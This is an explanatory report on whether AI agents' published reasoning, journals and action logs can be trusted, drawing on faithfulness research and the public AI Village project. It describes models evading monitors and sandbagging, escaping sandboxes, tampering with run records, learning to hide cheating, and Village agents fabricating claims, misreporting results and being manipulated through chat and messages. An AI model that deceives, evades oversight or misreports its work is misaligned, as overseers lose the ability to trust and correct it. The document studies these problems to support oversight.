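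*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used simple probes to predict the choice that agents make most often, whether to call a tool. In all four combinations of two models and two sets of tasks, the probes were over 90% accurate before the model had written any reasoning, and in three they were over 95% accurate.

A probe's high accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model had already decided. Anyone who saw an email asking when the October talk starts could guess that the agent would open the calendar, and a probe may be predicting the call from the same information. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't ranked them correctly about 89% to 96% of the time across six models. But whether a task needs a tool depends on the task and the model's abilities, and a model may encode that need and still choose badly.

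*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) identifies another problem with probes, which can seem to have found a decision when they have found only the next word. In its tests, probes did no better than chance at reading the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it, but reached 85.7% one token before. It also reports that the final answer did dominate in a different model and task. Mistaking the next word for a decision is a serious problem for probes that read the middle of a chain of thought, but it can hardly explain a prediction made before the chain begins.

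The better evidence in *Therefore I am. I Think* comes from an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a tool call, then let it reason as usual. In most cases the reasoning grew longer, as the model either resisted the push or rationalised it. When it rationalised, a reader would have seen plausible reasons for a choice the researchers had caused.

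These findings are consistent with METR's result. A model can decide whether to open a calendar in a single step, without writing out its reasoning, but it needed written reasoning to use the clues in METR's harder cases. Agents regularly do both kinds of task. Readers should therefore trust a reasoning trace more where the agent works through something difficult than where it writes a sentence or two before a routine action.

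### How well readers spot the problem

Researchers have also tested how well various tools detect unfaithful reasoning, which requires examples already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues supplied a collection of these, called BonaFide, in 2026. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests several detectors, including its own, VERITAS, on a part of BonaFide that comes from the hint test. About seven in eight of the examples are unfaithful, so a detector could score well by labelling them all unfaithful. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples and gives such a detector a score of 50%. The table gives results for the model Qwen3.

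| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A language model's reading of the text | 58% |
| The model's word probabilities as it reasons | 74% |
| Internal activity at the end of the reasoning | 82% |
| Internal activity throughout the reasoning (VERITAS) | 85% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the language model in the first row, because the last two detectors were trained on labelled examples. The labels also depend on what a missing hint proves, which is disputed. Still, someone reading a public feed is in the same position as that language model, with access to the text but not the network, and the model did only slightly better than chance.

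Researchers can also alter the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably had little effect on the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared five such methods with its own labels on a set of logic questions. The best score for any method on any of four models was 29.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

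*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on human readers. The researchers recruited 800 people online and showed each one a picture with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that verdict. For most participants, the researchers had added one kind of flaw to originally sound reasoning. Each participant said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

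| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Their table also shows that trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contradicted itself or made something up, so people did respond to what they read. Confident wording made them less likely to report an error but barely changed their trust.

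The missing steps are more worrying. Most people overlooked them, and AI models that checked the same texts also found them much harder to detect than the other flaws. Omissions were also the most common of the three kinds of flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models. A failure on the hint test is also an omission, but it is harder to find because the text can look complete.

The study cannot show whether publishing reasoning helps people catch mistakes, because all its participants saw reasoning and none saw only the verdict. The researchers also asked participants whether there was an error, which gave them more prompting to look for one than a casual reader of a feed would get. The verdicts were moral judgements, which readers often cannot check against facts. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made systems seem more reliable even when they were wrong. That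 risk seems greatest for readers who already like what the agent did.

Specialists can also trust written reasoning too readily. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the text as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the estimate was 17 out of 27.

### Journals, memory records and action logs

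Nearly all these experiments concern the chain of thought, and their results don't carry over to a journal. A journal is closer to the answers in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which left out the hint twice as often as they mentioned it. OpenAI's December 2025 work has an even closer comparison. The researchers asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", while its original reasoning was still in view. A monitor got more information when it could read the model's new chain of thought than when it had only the reply. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user".

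An agent writing a diary in the evening is in a worse position than those models because its reasoning from the morning may have dropped out of the context window. If so, the agent can no longer recall any influence it didn't write down. Memory records have the same weakness, though they have no outside audience unless the operator publishes them.

An operator could run the hint test on a journal. The history society might send its agent a harmless test email in the chairman's name requesting a change to the events page. If the agent makes the change, the society can check whether that evening's entry mentions the request. A few dozen such trials, spread over some months and mixed with ordinary mail, would give a rough estimate of how often the agent's journal mentions such requests when it acts on them. The society would have to repeat the trials whenever it changed the model.

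The action log doesn't depend on the model's reasoning being faithful, because the model doesn't write the log. But the log doesn't record motives, and OpenAI's monitors did much worse when they were given only actions and outputs. A reader with both records can use the reasoning for leads and the log to check them. If the agent writes that it is changing the page because the chairman told it to, the log will contain the email with that instruction, and anyone can check who sent it. The email may have been the reason even if the agent doesn't mention it.

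## Experiments on whether readers change what a model writes

An audience could change an agent's record in three ways. The agent might write differently because it knows people are reading, a developer might train the model on readers' reactions, and published records might end up in the training data for later models. Researchers have begun to test the first directly. Most of the evidence on the other two comes from training experiments that didn't involve public feeds.

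### Whether models can control their reasoning

An agent can tailor its chain of thought to readers only if it can control what it writes there, and in early 2026 models mostly couldn't. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words the problem would normally call for. A model's score was the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

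The scores ran from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the scores. OpenAI took the low scores as good news, because a model that can't avoid a word probably can't disguise a plan either, but said it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low.

They rose within months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reran the question-answering part of the test and compared chains of thought of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a separate test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives the results.

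| Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |

In one example, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 and Astra to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning about a physics question. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to comply and then didn't, while Astra complied from the first word. Both answered correctly. In another example, Astra was told not to think about the question at all. It wrote about something unrelated and still answered correctly, so a reader of its reasoning would have learned nothing about where the answer came from.

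Other recent models show the same trend. They are better than earlier models at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI published these findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures. AISI had predicted in May that oversight of AI systems would erode. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the technical report behind the December post, found that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

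AISI also measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. These are estimates, and after its September tests AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if the increase is even roughly right, a model can now leave much of its reasoning out of its chain of thought and still get the answer right.

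These results all concern what models are able to do. AISI's finding about omitted content comes from tests with explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

### What models do when they know someone is reading

In few experiments have researchers told a model who will read its reasoning, and in those the reader was a monitor looking for misconduct. Researchers do not yet seem to have run an experiment in which they told an agent that the public will read its thoughts.

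In the early 2026 study, telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control scores slightly. OpenAI later ran two tests on Astra. In one, it instructed Astra to break into a decoy computer system, because the model seldom did so on its own. In some runs, OpenAI added a message saying that a monitor was reading the reasoning, but it did not ask the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack in the runs without the message. When the message was included, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer.

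In the other test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice exam on dangerous subjects, and in some runs added a sentence saying that its reasoning was monitored. But the monitor detected the deliberate mistakes about as often with that sentence as without it. Its success rate fell sharply, to below 11%, only when OpenAI explicitly told Astra to avoid detection. With the same instruction, the monitor still caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

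This might be because the message in the decoy test also told Astra that the monitor could not see its actions, while the message in the exam test mentioned only the monitoring. An operator who publishes an agent's reasoning but keeps the action log private, and tells the agent so, puts the agent in a position closer to the decoy test. But OpenAI had ordered the misconduct in both tests, so neither shows how an agent would write about ordinary correspondence.

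Models may also behave as though they have a reader when nobody has mentioned one. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This makes the effect of publication harder to measure. If a model already reasons as though someone is watching, telling it about an audience may change little, and comparing runs where it was and wasn't told would not show the influence of a reader it assumed in both.

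On coding tasks where models tend to cheat, OpenAI prompted Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable, and a monitor caught no more of the cheating than usual. The monitor caught less when the prompt asked for less monitorable reasoning. If that holds for other tasks, a line in the history society's prompt asking the agent to be candid with members would do little.

### What a fuller record still reveals

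Astra could not hide everything from monitors. OpenAI gave it difficult maths problems to solve secretly during a programming job, choosing problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to work through. A monitor that saw everything the model wrote and did always noticed the extra work. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning behind ordinary-looking text. In the decoy test, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions also caught every attack.

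The action log alone is less reliable. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and systems an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

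These results favour publishing reasoning and actions together, if an operator publishes either. Even with both, some kinds of misconduct are hard to detect. In the exam test, OpenAI also ran part of its regular monitoring system on the complete record, and the system detected almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes. A wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model could have done better. Someone following a public feed has the same difficulty recognising when an agent does less than it could.

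An agent might also tamper with the record. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. An operator who wants readers to rely on an action log should therefore keep it where the agent has no write access.

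Most public feeds can contain only a provider's summaries, and those can be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Readers of a feed with such gaps couldn't tell whether the model had written less or the provider hadn't returned a summary. AISI also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases. An operator with access to such raw text would be tempted to have a person or another model tidy it up for readers.

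### A test that an operator could run

The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. The history society could remove the personal details from a batch of old emails and have its agent handle each one twice in a test copy of its system. The prompt would say that members read the agent's thoughts online the first time, and would not mention readers the second time. Some of the emails would contain a planted request in the chairman's name, as in the journal test. The society could then compare the two sets of reasoning for length, mentions of the request and expressions of doubt.

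Suppose the agent mentions the chairman's request in its reasoning 40% of the time without an audience and 30% of the time with one. With 100 emails in each version of the experiment, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 350 emails in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That is a lot for a history society, but easy for a company that runs thousands of agents. Companies could also vary the audience by telling the agent that its readers are auditors, admirers or people who want it switched off.

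### When approval becomes a reward

In the experiments so far, the model stayed the same and only its prompt mentioned a reader. Training changes the model, so the effects last after the prompt is removed. What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on which text the scorer can see.

Suppose a model earns one point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests always passes. The developer notices the model writing about the trick in its chain of thought and deducts 0.8 points each time.

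| What the model does | Average score before the penalty | Average score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honesty scores higher than open cheating, as the developer intended, but silent cheating still scores highest. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because it never applies to silent cheating. Training can reinforce silent cheating only if the model happens to try it.

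In an experiment reported in March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training for "bad thoughts", meaning reasoning in which it planned to cheat. The model stopped writing those thoughts but went on cheating. OpenAI says it still avoids putting such pressure directly on its frontier models' reasoning.

The damage may be repairable. Researchers had trained one of Bakker and Anwar's three test models against a monitor, and the extra training stage made its reasoning easier to monitor again. But someone has to know the reasoning has deteriorated before they can repair it, and a reader of a public feed would have no earlier version to compare it with.

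A scorer that never sees the reasoning can still influence it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The experiment tested what the models did, not how openly they wrote, but it suggests that long training can make a model attend to whoever gives out the reward. If followers gave out the reward, the model might attend to them too.

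OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can raise a model's control over its reasoning, but it doesn't always. In the early 2026 study, one small open model's control score fell more than tenfold as it trained on maths. OpenAI is fairly confident that a change in architecture did not cause the jump in Astra, and is still investigating what did.

OpenAI's report on Astra describes a test in which a patient's opinion swayed the model's answers to health questions. Astra acknowledged this influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but in its chains of thought it gave reasons that looked independent of the patient's view. On coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary tidying of the code, while its predecessor more plainly called it a way around the rules. One possible explanation is that training improved only the text that graders see. OpenAI doesn't propose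 this explanation, and says the softer wording isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment.

### When a public audience would have this effect

Likes and replies on an agent's feed don't change the model by themselves. Public approval acts as a reward only if someone collects the reactions, matches them to the text that provoked them, and uses them to adjust the model. Most operators rent a model from a provider and can't adjust it themselves.

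An operator who runs a downloadable model could quite easily train it on readers' reactions. Suppose the operator keeps the 1,000 published thoughts that got the most likes and trains the model to write more like them. If readers enjoy confidence and wit, few of those thoughts will include the agent admitting a mistake, so the model would learn to write fewer admissions even though the operator never penalised them. A social media company that runs its own models could do the same on a far larger scale, since it holds both the posts and the reactions. Training only on journal entries would harm the chain of thought less, but the experiments don't rule out that a style learned in one kind of text spreads to the other.

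An operator who keeps rewriting the prompt until readers are happy with the text applies a weaker form of this pressure. OpenAI's early 2026 study automated a similar process, searching for prompts that gave models more control over their reasoning. It found some, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. That is mildly reassuring, although the models in that study had far less control to begin with than Astra has. The reassurance doesn't extend to journals, because models easily follow instructions about the style of their ordinary output.

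### When published records become training text

Developers train new models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Anything an agent publishes may therefore influence later models, including those from other companies. An operator can forbid training on its data, as the AI Village does, but this only stops developers who respect the ban.

Training on text about AI seems to affect how models behave. *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, tested this by training models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI systems that behaved well or badly. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices on the researchers' test from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

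Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models that had already been through basic training. Stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow both reduced misbehaviour. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test scores but not its results on separate audits. Examples that include some explanation of why an AI acted well may therefore teach more than examples of the right choice alone.

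A truthful public journal could supply text of this kind. For example, the society's agent might write that it found it had put the wrong time on the events page, told the secretary and corrected it, which would be a true story about an AI behaving well. The action log would contain the same correction without the reasons, which is probably less useful for this purpose. Journals could also supply examples of bad behavior, such as entries that excuse mistakes, flatter followers or play up an agent's rebellious side, and readers may well share those more widely.

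Another risk is that published reasoning could change how later models write about their conduct. OpenAI found that training on model-written text can give a model more control over its reasoning. In Bakker and Anwar's study, one of the test models had become harder to monitor after training on synthetic documents, which researchers produce for training. Training on text alone, with no reward or penalty, can therefore make reasoning less informative. If the web fills up with chains of thought that agents wrote for an audience, later models may learn to write theirs for an audience too. The same feeds could improve how later models behave while making their reasoning harder to trust.

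The size of any of these effects is unknown, but a single feed can hardly matter. An agent that publishes 300 words a day produces about 110,000 words a year, while developers train large models on trillions. In the experiments, researchers selected the text and added it in quantity. Public journals would come closer to those conditions if thousands of agents kept them, or if a developer selected them as good examples of how an agent should write. That developer could choose only honest entries, which gives it much more influence over the result than any individual operator has.

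## The AI Village, a group of agents on public view since April 2025

Those experiments were controlled and mostly short. The AI Village provides less controlled evidence, from agents that have run for more than a year and a half. Sage, the charity behind the website AI Digest, has run the Village's agents in public every weekday since 1 April 2025.

### How the Village works

Each agent runs on a different model, from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. It has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and shares a group chat with the others. Staff set a new goal every week or so, such as selling T-shirts or reducing global poverty, and then mostly leave the agents alone. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's review of its first nine months, Tekofsky writes that visitors to the site can replay old sessions and read the chat and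 the agents' reasoning and memories.

The software prompts each agent to add to its memory after every 40 actions and to shorten the memory when it gets too long. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so an agent can act on something it wrote months earlier.

The Village began with four agents that ran for two hours a day. By June 2026 it had more than 15, running for four hours a day, and Binksmith put the cost at about $10,000 a month. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined in April 2025, has taken 358,414 actions on its computer and sent 43,181 messages, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page.

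The reasoning on display is at least partly summaries. Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers with no connection to the project, noticed this when the Gemini agents' thoughts filled with swearing and the phrase "easy peasy", while their chat messages and memories sounded the same as before. Some of the thoughts began with a reminder that the user wanted the writer to be Gemini 2.5. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, they suspect that a smaller model was summarising the reasoning while playing the part of Gemini. During one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the leading agents in chat, but two of them were "smug bastards" in its displayed thoughts. The viewers couldn't tell whether the insult came from Gemini or from the summariser.

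### Three hundred emails

In October 2025 the agents were trying to reduce global poverty. They built a web page that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered, sending separate refusals to two agents, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet reasoned that the refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and Opus wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus's memory contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim, but nothing connecting them.

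Within two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and, for a later goal, to games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Other models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 sent seven with similar fabrications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones.

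Tekofsky found no plan to lie in the Claude agents' reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up player numbers for a puzzle game, its reasoning mentioned only "user growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which would look like ordinary marketing on its own. People could tell from Heifer's replies, which were in the same record, that the claims about Heifer were false.

That article, from November 2025, reported that nobody had yet noticed an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. The project then searched 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would fabricate something and then did so, for instance by reporting a web address that didn't exist or an action it had never taken. Some of the 64 may date from after November, but a systematic search also finds cases that occasional readers miss. A closed project could have run the same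 search on its own files, so publication matters here mainly because it lets outsiders repeat the search.

The 64 cases amount to about one in every 1,700 summaries. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents made things up, because most of the summaries concern clicks and typing. The search could also find only fabrications that an agent had announced, so it would not have counted the emails about Heifer.

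### What happened after people found the problem

The article about the emails was public for a month before the agents' behaviour changed. For Christmas, staff asked the agents to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent a long thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike responded furiously on Bluesky.

By the following day, Willison (2025) had worked out what happened, as he describes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The Village site was sending full transcripts to his browser, so he saved them and had a coding agent search them for Pike's name. They showed that Opus had got Pike's address from the public record of a change to Go's code, then needed several sessions to fill in the email and press send. It had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning. An outsider could therefore establish,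 without the operator's help, who sent the email, why, and who else had received one, which few other AI products would have allowed.

The transcripts also contained Pike's address, which Willison removed before quoting them. The email ended with a notice that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default, so Pike learned of this only after an agent had included him.

Willison's main objection was that no agent should email a stranger, even with accurate information, unless a person had reviewed the message first. Binksmith replied that staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and should probably have done so during the poverty goal. The project later added a rule that agents must submit the recipient and text before contacting a stranger. Staff approve the message only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient.

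This is the discipline effect working on an operator, but slowly. The operator changed its rule because a well-known recipient complained angrily and other people could back up the complaint from the transcripts. Publishing the evidence in November hadn't changed the rule, and neither had writing an article about it. A less famous recipient might have waited longer.

### Checking what agents said against what they did

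The agents often gave wrong accounts of their own work. During a contest to play as many games as possible, Claude Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at mahjong, but Tekofsky found that it had never matched a single pair of tiles. When viewers asked for a vote on whether OpenAI's o3 should remain the group's leader, o3 announced a result in its favour without checking the count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

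o3 also made the error that wasted the most time. In 2025, while the agents were planning a live reading of a story they had written, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that didn't exist. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents then spent four days looking for the contents. Several people told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" it from its own mailbox, and the result contained the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk.

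Several agents had recorded that list in their memories, but they had all got it from o3. Someone who read only the memories would have had good reason to believe in the list, because the records appeared independent. The earlier messages let a person trace the claim to its first appearance and see that it had no basis.

A log doesn't settle every dispute, at least not for the agents. Kozobarich describes a day when they searched for another document that didn't exist. When staff told them so, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting and pointed to the logs, which proved only that they had searched.

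Few people will read raw logs, so most will depend on summaries, and the Village's are not very reliable. A Claude model writes the ones on its timeline, which carry a warning that they might contain inaccuracies. AI Digest's summary of the games contest credits Opus 4.1 with finishing the mahjong game. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, which covers a contest to sell merchandise, lists no sales for o3, which had eight orders, and 40 orders on the final day for Opus 4, which finished with 24. Opus had misread its own sales page, so the summariser seems to have relied on the agent's claim. If an operator publishes a summary like this with the logs, readers can mistake an agent's error for a finding.

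### A day spent on a comment that did exist

An incident from November 2025 shows how much of the record an outsider may need. The agents were writing Substack blogs that week, and a subscriber to Claude Opus 4.5's blog asked in a comment whether a model trained to follow instructions might be too gullible to work alone for long. The subscriber suggested that Opus write a post about it. Opus replied to the comment and mentioned the exchange in the group chat.

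Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the message in the chat and assumed the comment was on its own blog. It searched there, found nothing, and said the comment didn't seem to exist. When Opus checked, Substack showed an empty reply box, so Opus concluded that it had only imagined replying. It replied again, then found both replies on the page. Even so, it published a post on gullibility repeating that it had hallucinated the first reply, and another reader corrected it.

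The subscriber worked this out from the chat, Opus's reasoning and the comments page, none of which would have been enough alone. The blog post was sincere and self-critical but wrong about the main event. The reasoning showed how Opus had gone wrong but contained the same error. Only the comments page could show that the first reply existed.

The subscriber was hardly a neutral observer, though. Without their comment, none of it would have happened.

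### Gemini's plea for help

On 9 July 2025, when it was supposed to be selling T-shirts in the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro published an article headed "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the text, in which Gemini wrote that it was "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures" and was leaving a message in a bottle for anyone who could see it.

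Gemini later wrote its own history of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which AI Digest published with staff corrections. Agents' journals are rarely published with a fact-check.

| Gemini's account | Staff's correction |
|---|---|
| Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form | The password manager was not at fault |
| Bugs broke the publish button, the file system, the terminal and the browser | Gemini mostly misclicked or filled in fields wrongly, though the terminal software did have one real fault |
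| It could not email for help | It had emailed the helpdesk, and ignored the reply |
| It raced to list its T-shirt on the last day | Its first shop opened 13 days before the contest closed, and had the T-shirt in it for the last five |

Going by these dates, Gemini published the plea about a week after its shop opened. The shop went on to make four sales and a profit of $22.

The plea is the kind of text that spreads well online, and a stranger who read it could reasonably have thought that an AI was suffering or that its operator had abandoned it. The record can't show whether a model like Gemini feels anything, but it does show that very little was wrong with the computer and that help had already arrived. If an operator published only its agent's posts, readers would see the plea but have no way to check it.

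Staff restarted the computer and explained the misclicks. A year later Gemini was writing about a "hostile, intelligent adversary" inside its system. This time staff asked the other agents to help, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that they changed its mind in nine minutes. The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. It went back to its assigned goals, though it still misclicked and blamed bugs.

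Memory probably made the problem worse. Tekofsky notes that Gemini kept recording interface errors during the contest, which led it to expect that the next misclick would also be a bug. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a different memory problem. When a staff member said the Gemini agents were mistaking their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing, and left out the staff member.

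### Readers who could answer back

At first, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Visitors solved CAPTCHAs, offered to make phone calls and taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Opus 4 had spent more than an hour trying to open its shop when a visitor noticed that the problem was the name it had chosen, which was too long. Another visitor suggested that the agents keep diaries, which AI Digest thought might either help their memory or distract them.

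Other visitors were less helpful, asking for emails about budgies, urging the agents to look at pictures of cats and promoting a "Liberation protocol". On the second day of the merchandise contest, visitors flooded the chat with invented market news that squirrel stocks had collapsed and Japanese bears were booming. Gemini dropped its planned design and drew a bear.

Staff closed the chat to humans soon afterwards. The project's pages give different dates for this. Binksmith's guide puts the closure in August 2025, but Tekofsky's review and the staff notes on Gemini's article put it during the contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July. The earlier date is more likely, since the review also describes the agents working without humans in the chat from July.

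The pranks wasted time and made the agents' behavior less useful as evidence. Gemini's choice of a bear, for example, was better evidence about the visitors than about Gemini. Binksmith writes that closing the chat let staff be confident that the agents had come up with their own strategies, but qualifies this with "probably" because people can still reach the agents by email and on other sites. In November, a stranger sent Opus 4.5 a private message on Substack saying that it was vital to remember two lines by Yeats. Opus saved them in its memory under a heading marked critical. The memories are public, so the stranger could have checked whether the trick had worked.

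After the chat closed, people could still read everything but could no longer reply in the same place, so the Village was no less transparent. An operator can decide separately whether the public can read and whether it can reply. The project now also runs a side Village of 11 agents that is open to humans, which keeps visitors' influence away from the main group.

### Who has time to read it

Binksmith admits that there is a great deal in the record that staff don't look into or notice. They have now offered researchers more than a year of it, with conditions. Other AI models could do some of the reading, as Willison's coding agent did. The agents that persuaded Gemini to change its mind were quick and mostly right.

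They did much worse in a game in March 2026. Twelve agents built a video game together, and each day some of them might be secretly assigned to slip in references to eggs. DeepSeek-V3.2 became suspicious of GPT-5 and claimed to find the word "egg" encoded in the blank spaces of its code. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* recounts that GPT-5 was innocent, but the other agents all voted with DeepSeek. In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 announced in chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped message, but by the end of the day the group had still come to doubt its own records.

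Those agents had a reason to suspect one another, and a model with a narrower job, such as comparing claims in emails with replies in an inbox, might do better. A person would still need to check what it found.

### How far the findings carry

Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs. They show that an agent can do something, but not how often agents do it or why. The Village usually runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's despair is characteristic of the model or came from a few unlucky notes in its first months. The agents also influence one another. Gemini's talk of broken software led others to doubt their own computers, and every agent lost more than eight hours because of o3's list.

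The project ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in different software for four months and noticed no major difference in ability. It also gave some of the Village's goals to single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole group. Neither comparison shows whether an audience changes what agents write, because all the agents in the Village are on public view and there is no private group to compare them with.

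Some of the agents also doubt that their situation is real. On 31 December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro referred in its reasoning to the date "in this simulation". An agent that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or may care less about the people it emails. This doubt weakens the claim that the Village shows how agents behave when nobody is testing them, but it is not a reason to prefer laboratory tests, where the same doubt occurs.

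### Whether public agents predict hidden ones

If agents on public view go wrong in the same ways as agents inside companies, outsiders could learn about company agents by watching the public ones. The Village's staff looked into this in 2026 by comparing what they had seen with OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that OpenAI was running for internal research organised themselves and took part in hacking.

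In both places, some agents appointed themselves leaders, divided up the work without being told to, left notes for one another and accepted instructions from other agents for no clear reason, while others refused to go along. Village agents had also cheated to score better, for instance by using a chess program in a tournament where they were meant to choose their own moves.

But the settings were very different. OpenAI had about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly working alone, with no internet access and no approved way to talk to each other. The Village had 27 different models with a shared chat and a helpdesk they could email. OpenAI's agents were mostly working on impossible tasks, while Village staff had never seen their agents turn to desperate measures over such a task. Staff suggest this is because nobody rewards or selects the Village's agents for success, which is plausible but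 untested. The Village also could not have shown how agents coordinate in secret, because its agents have always been free to talk openly.

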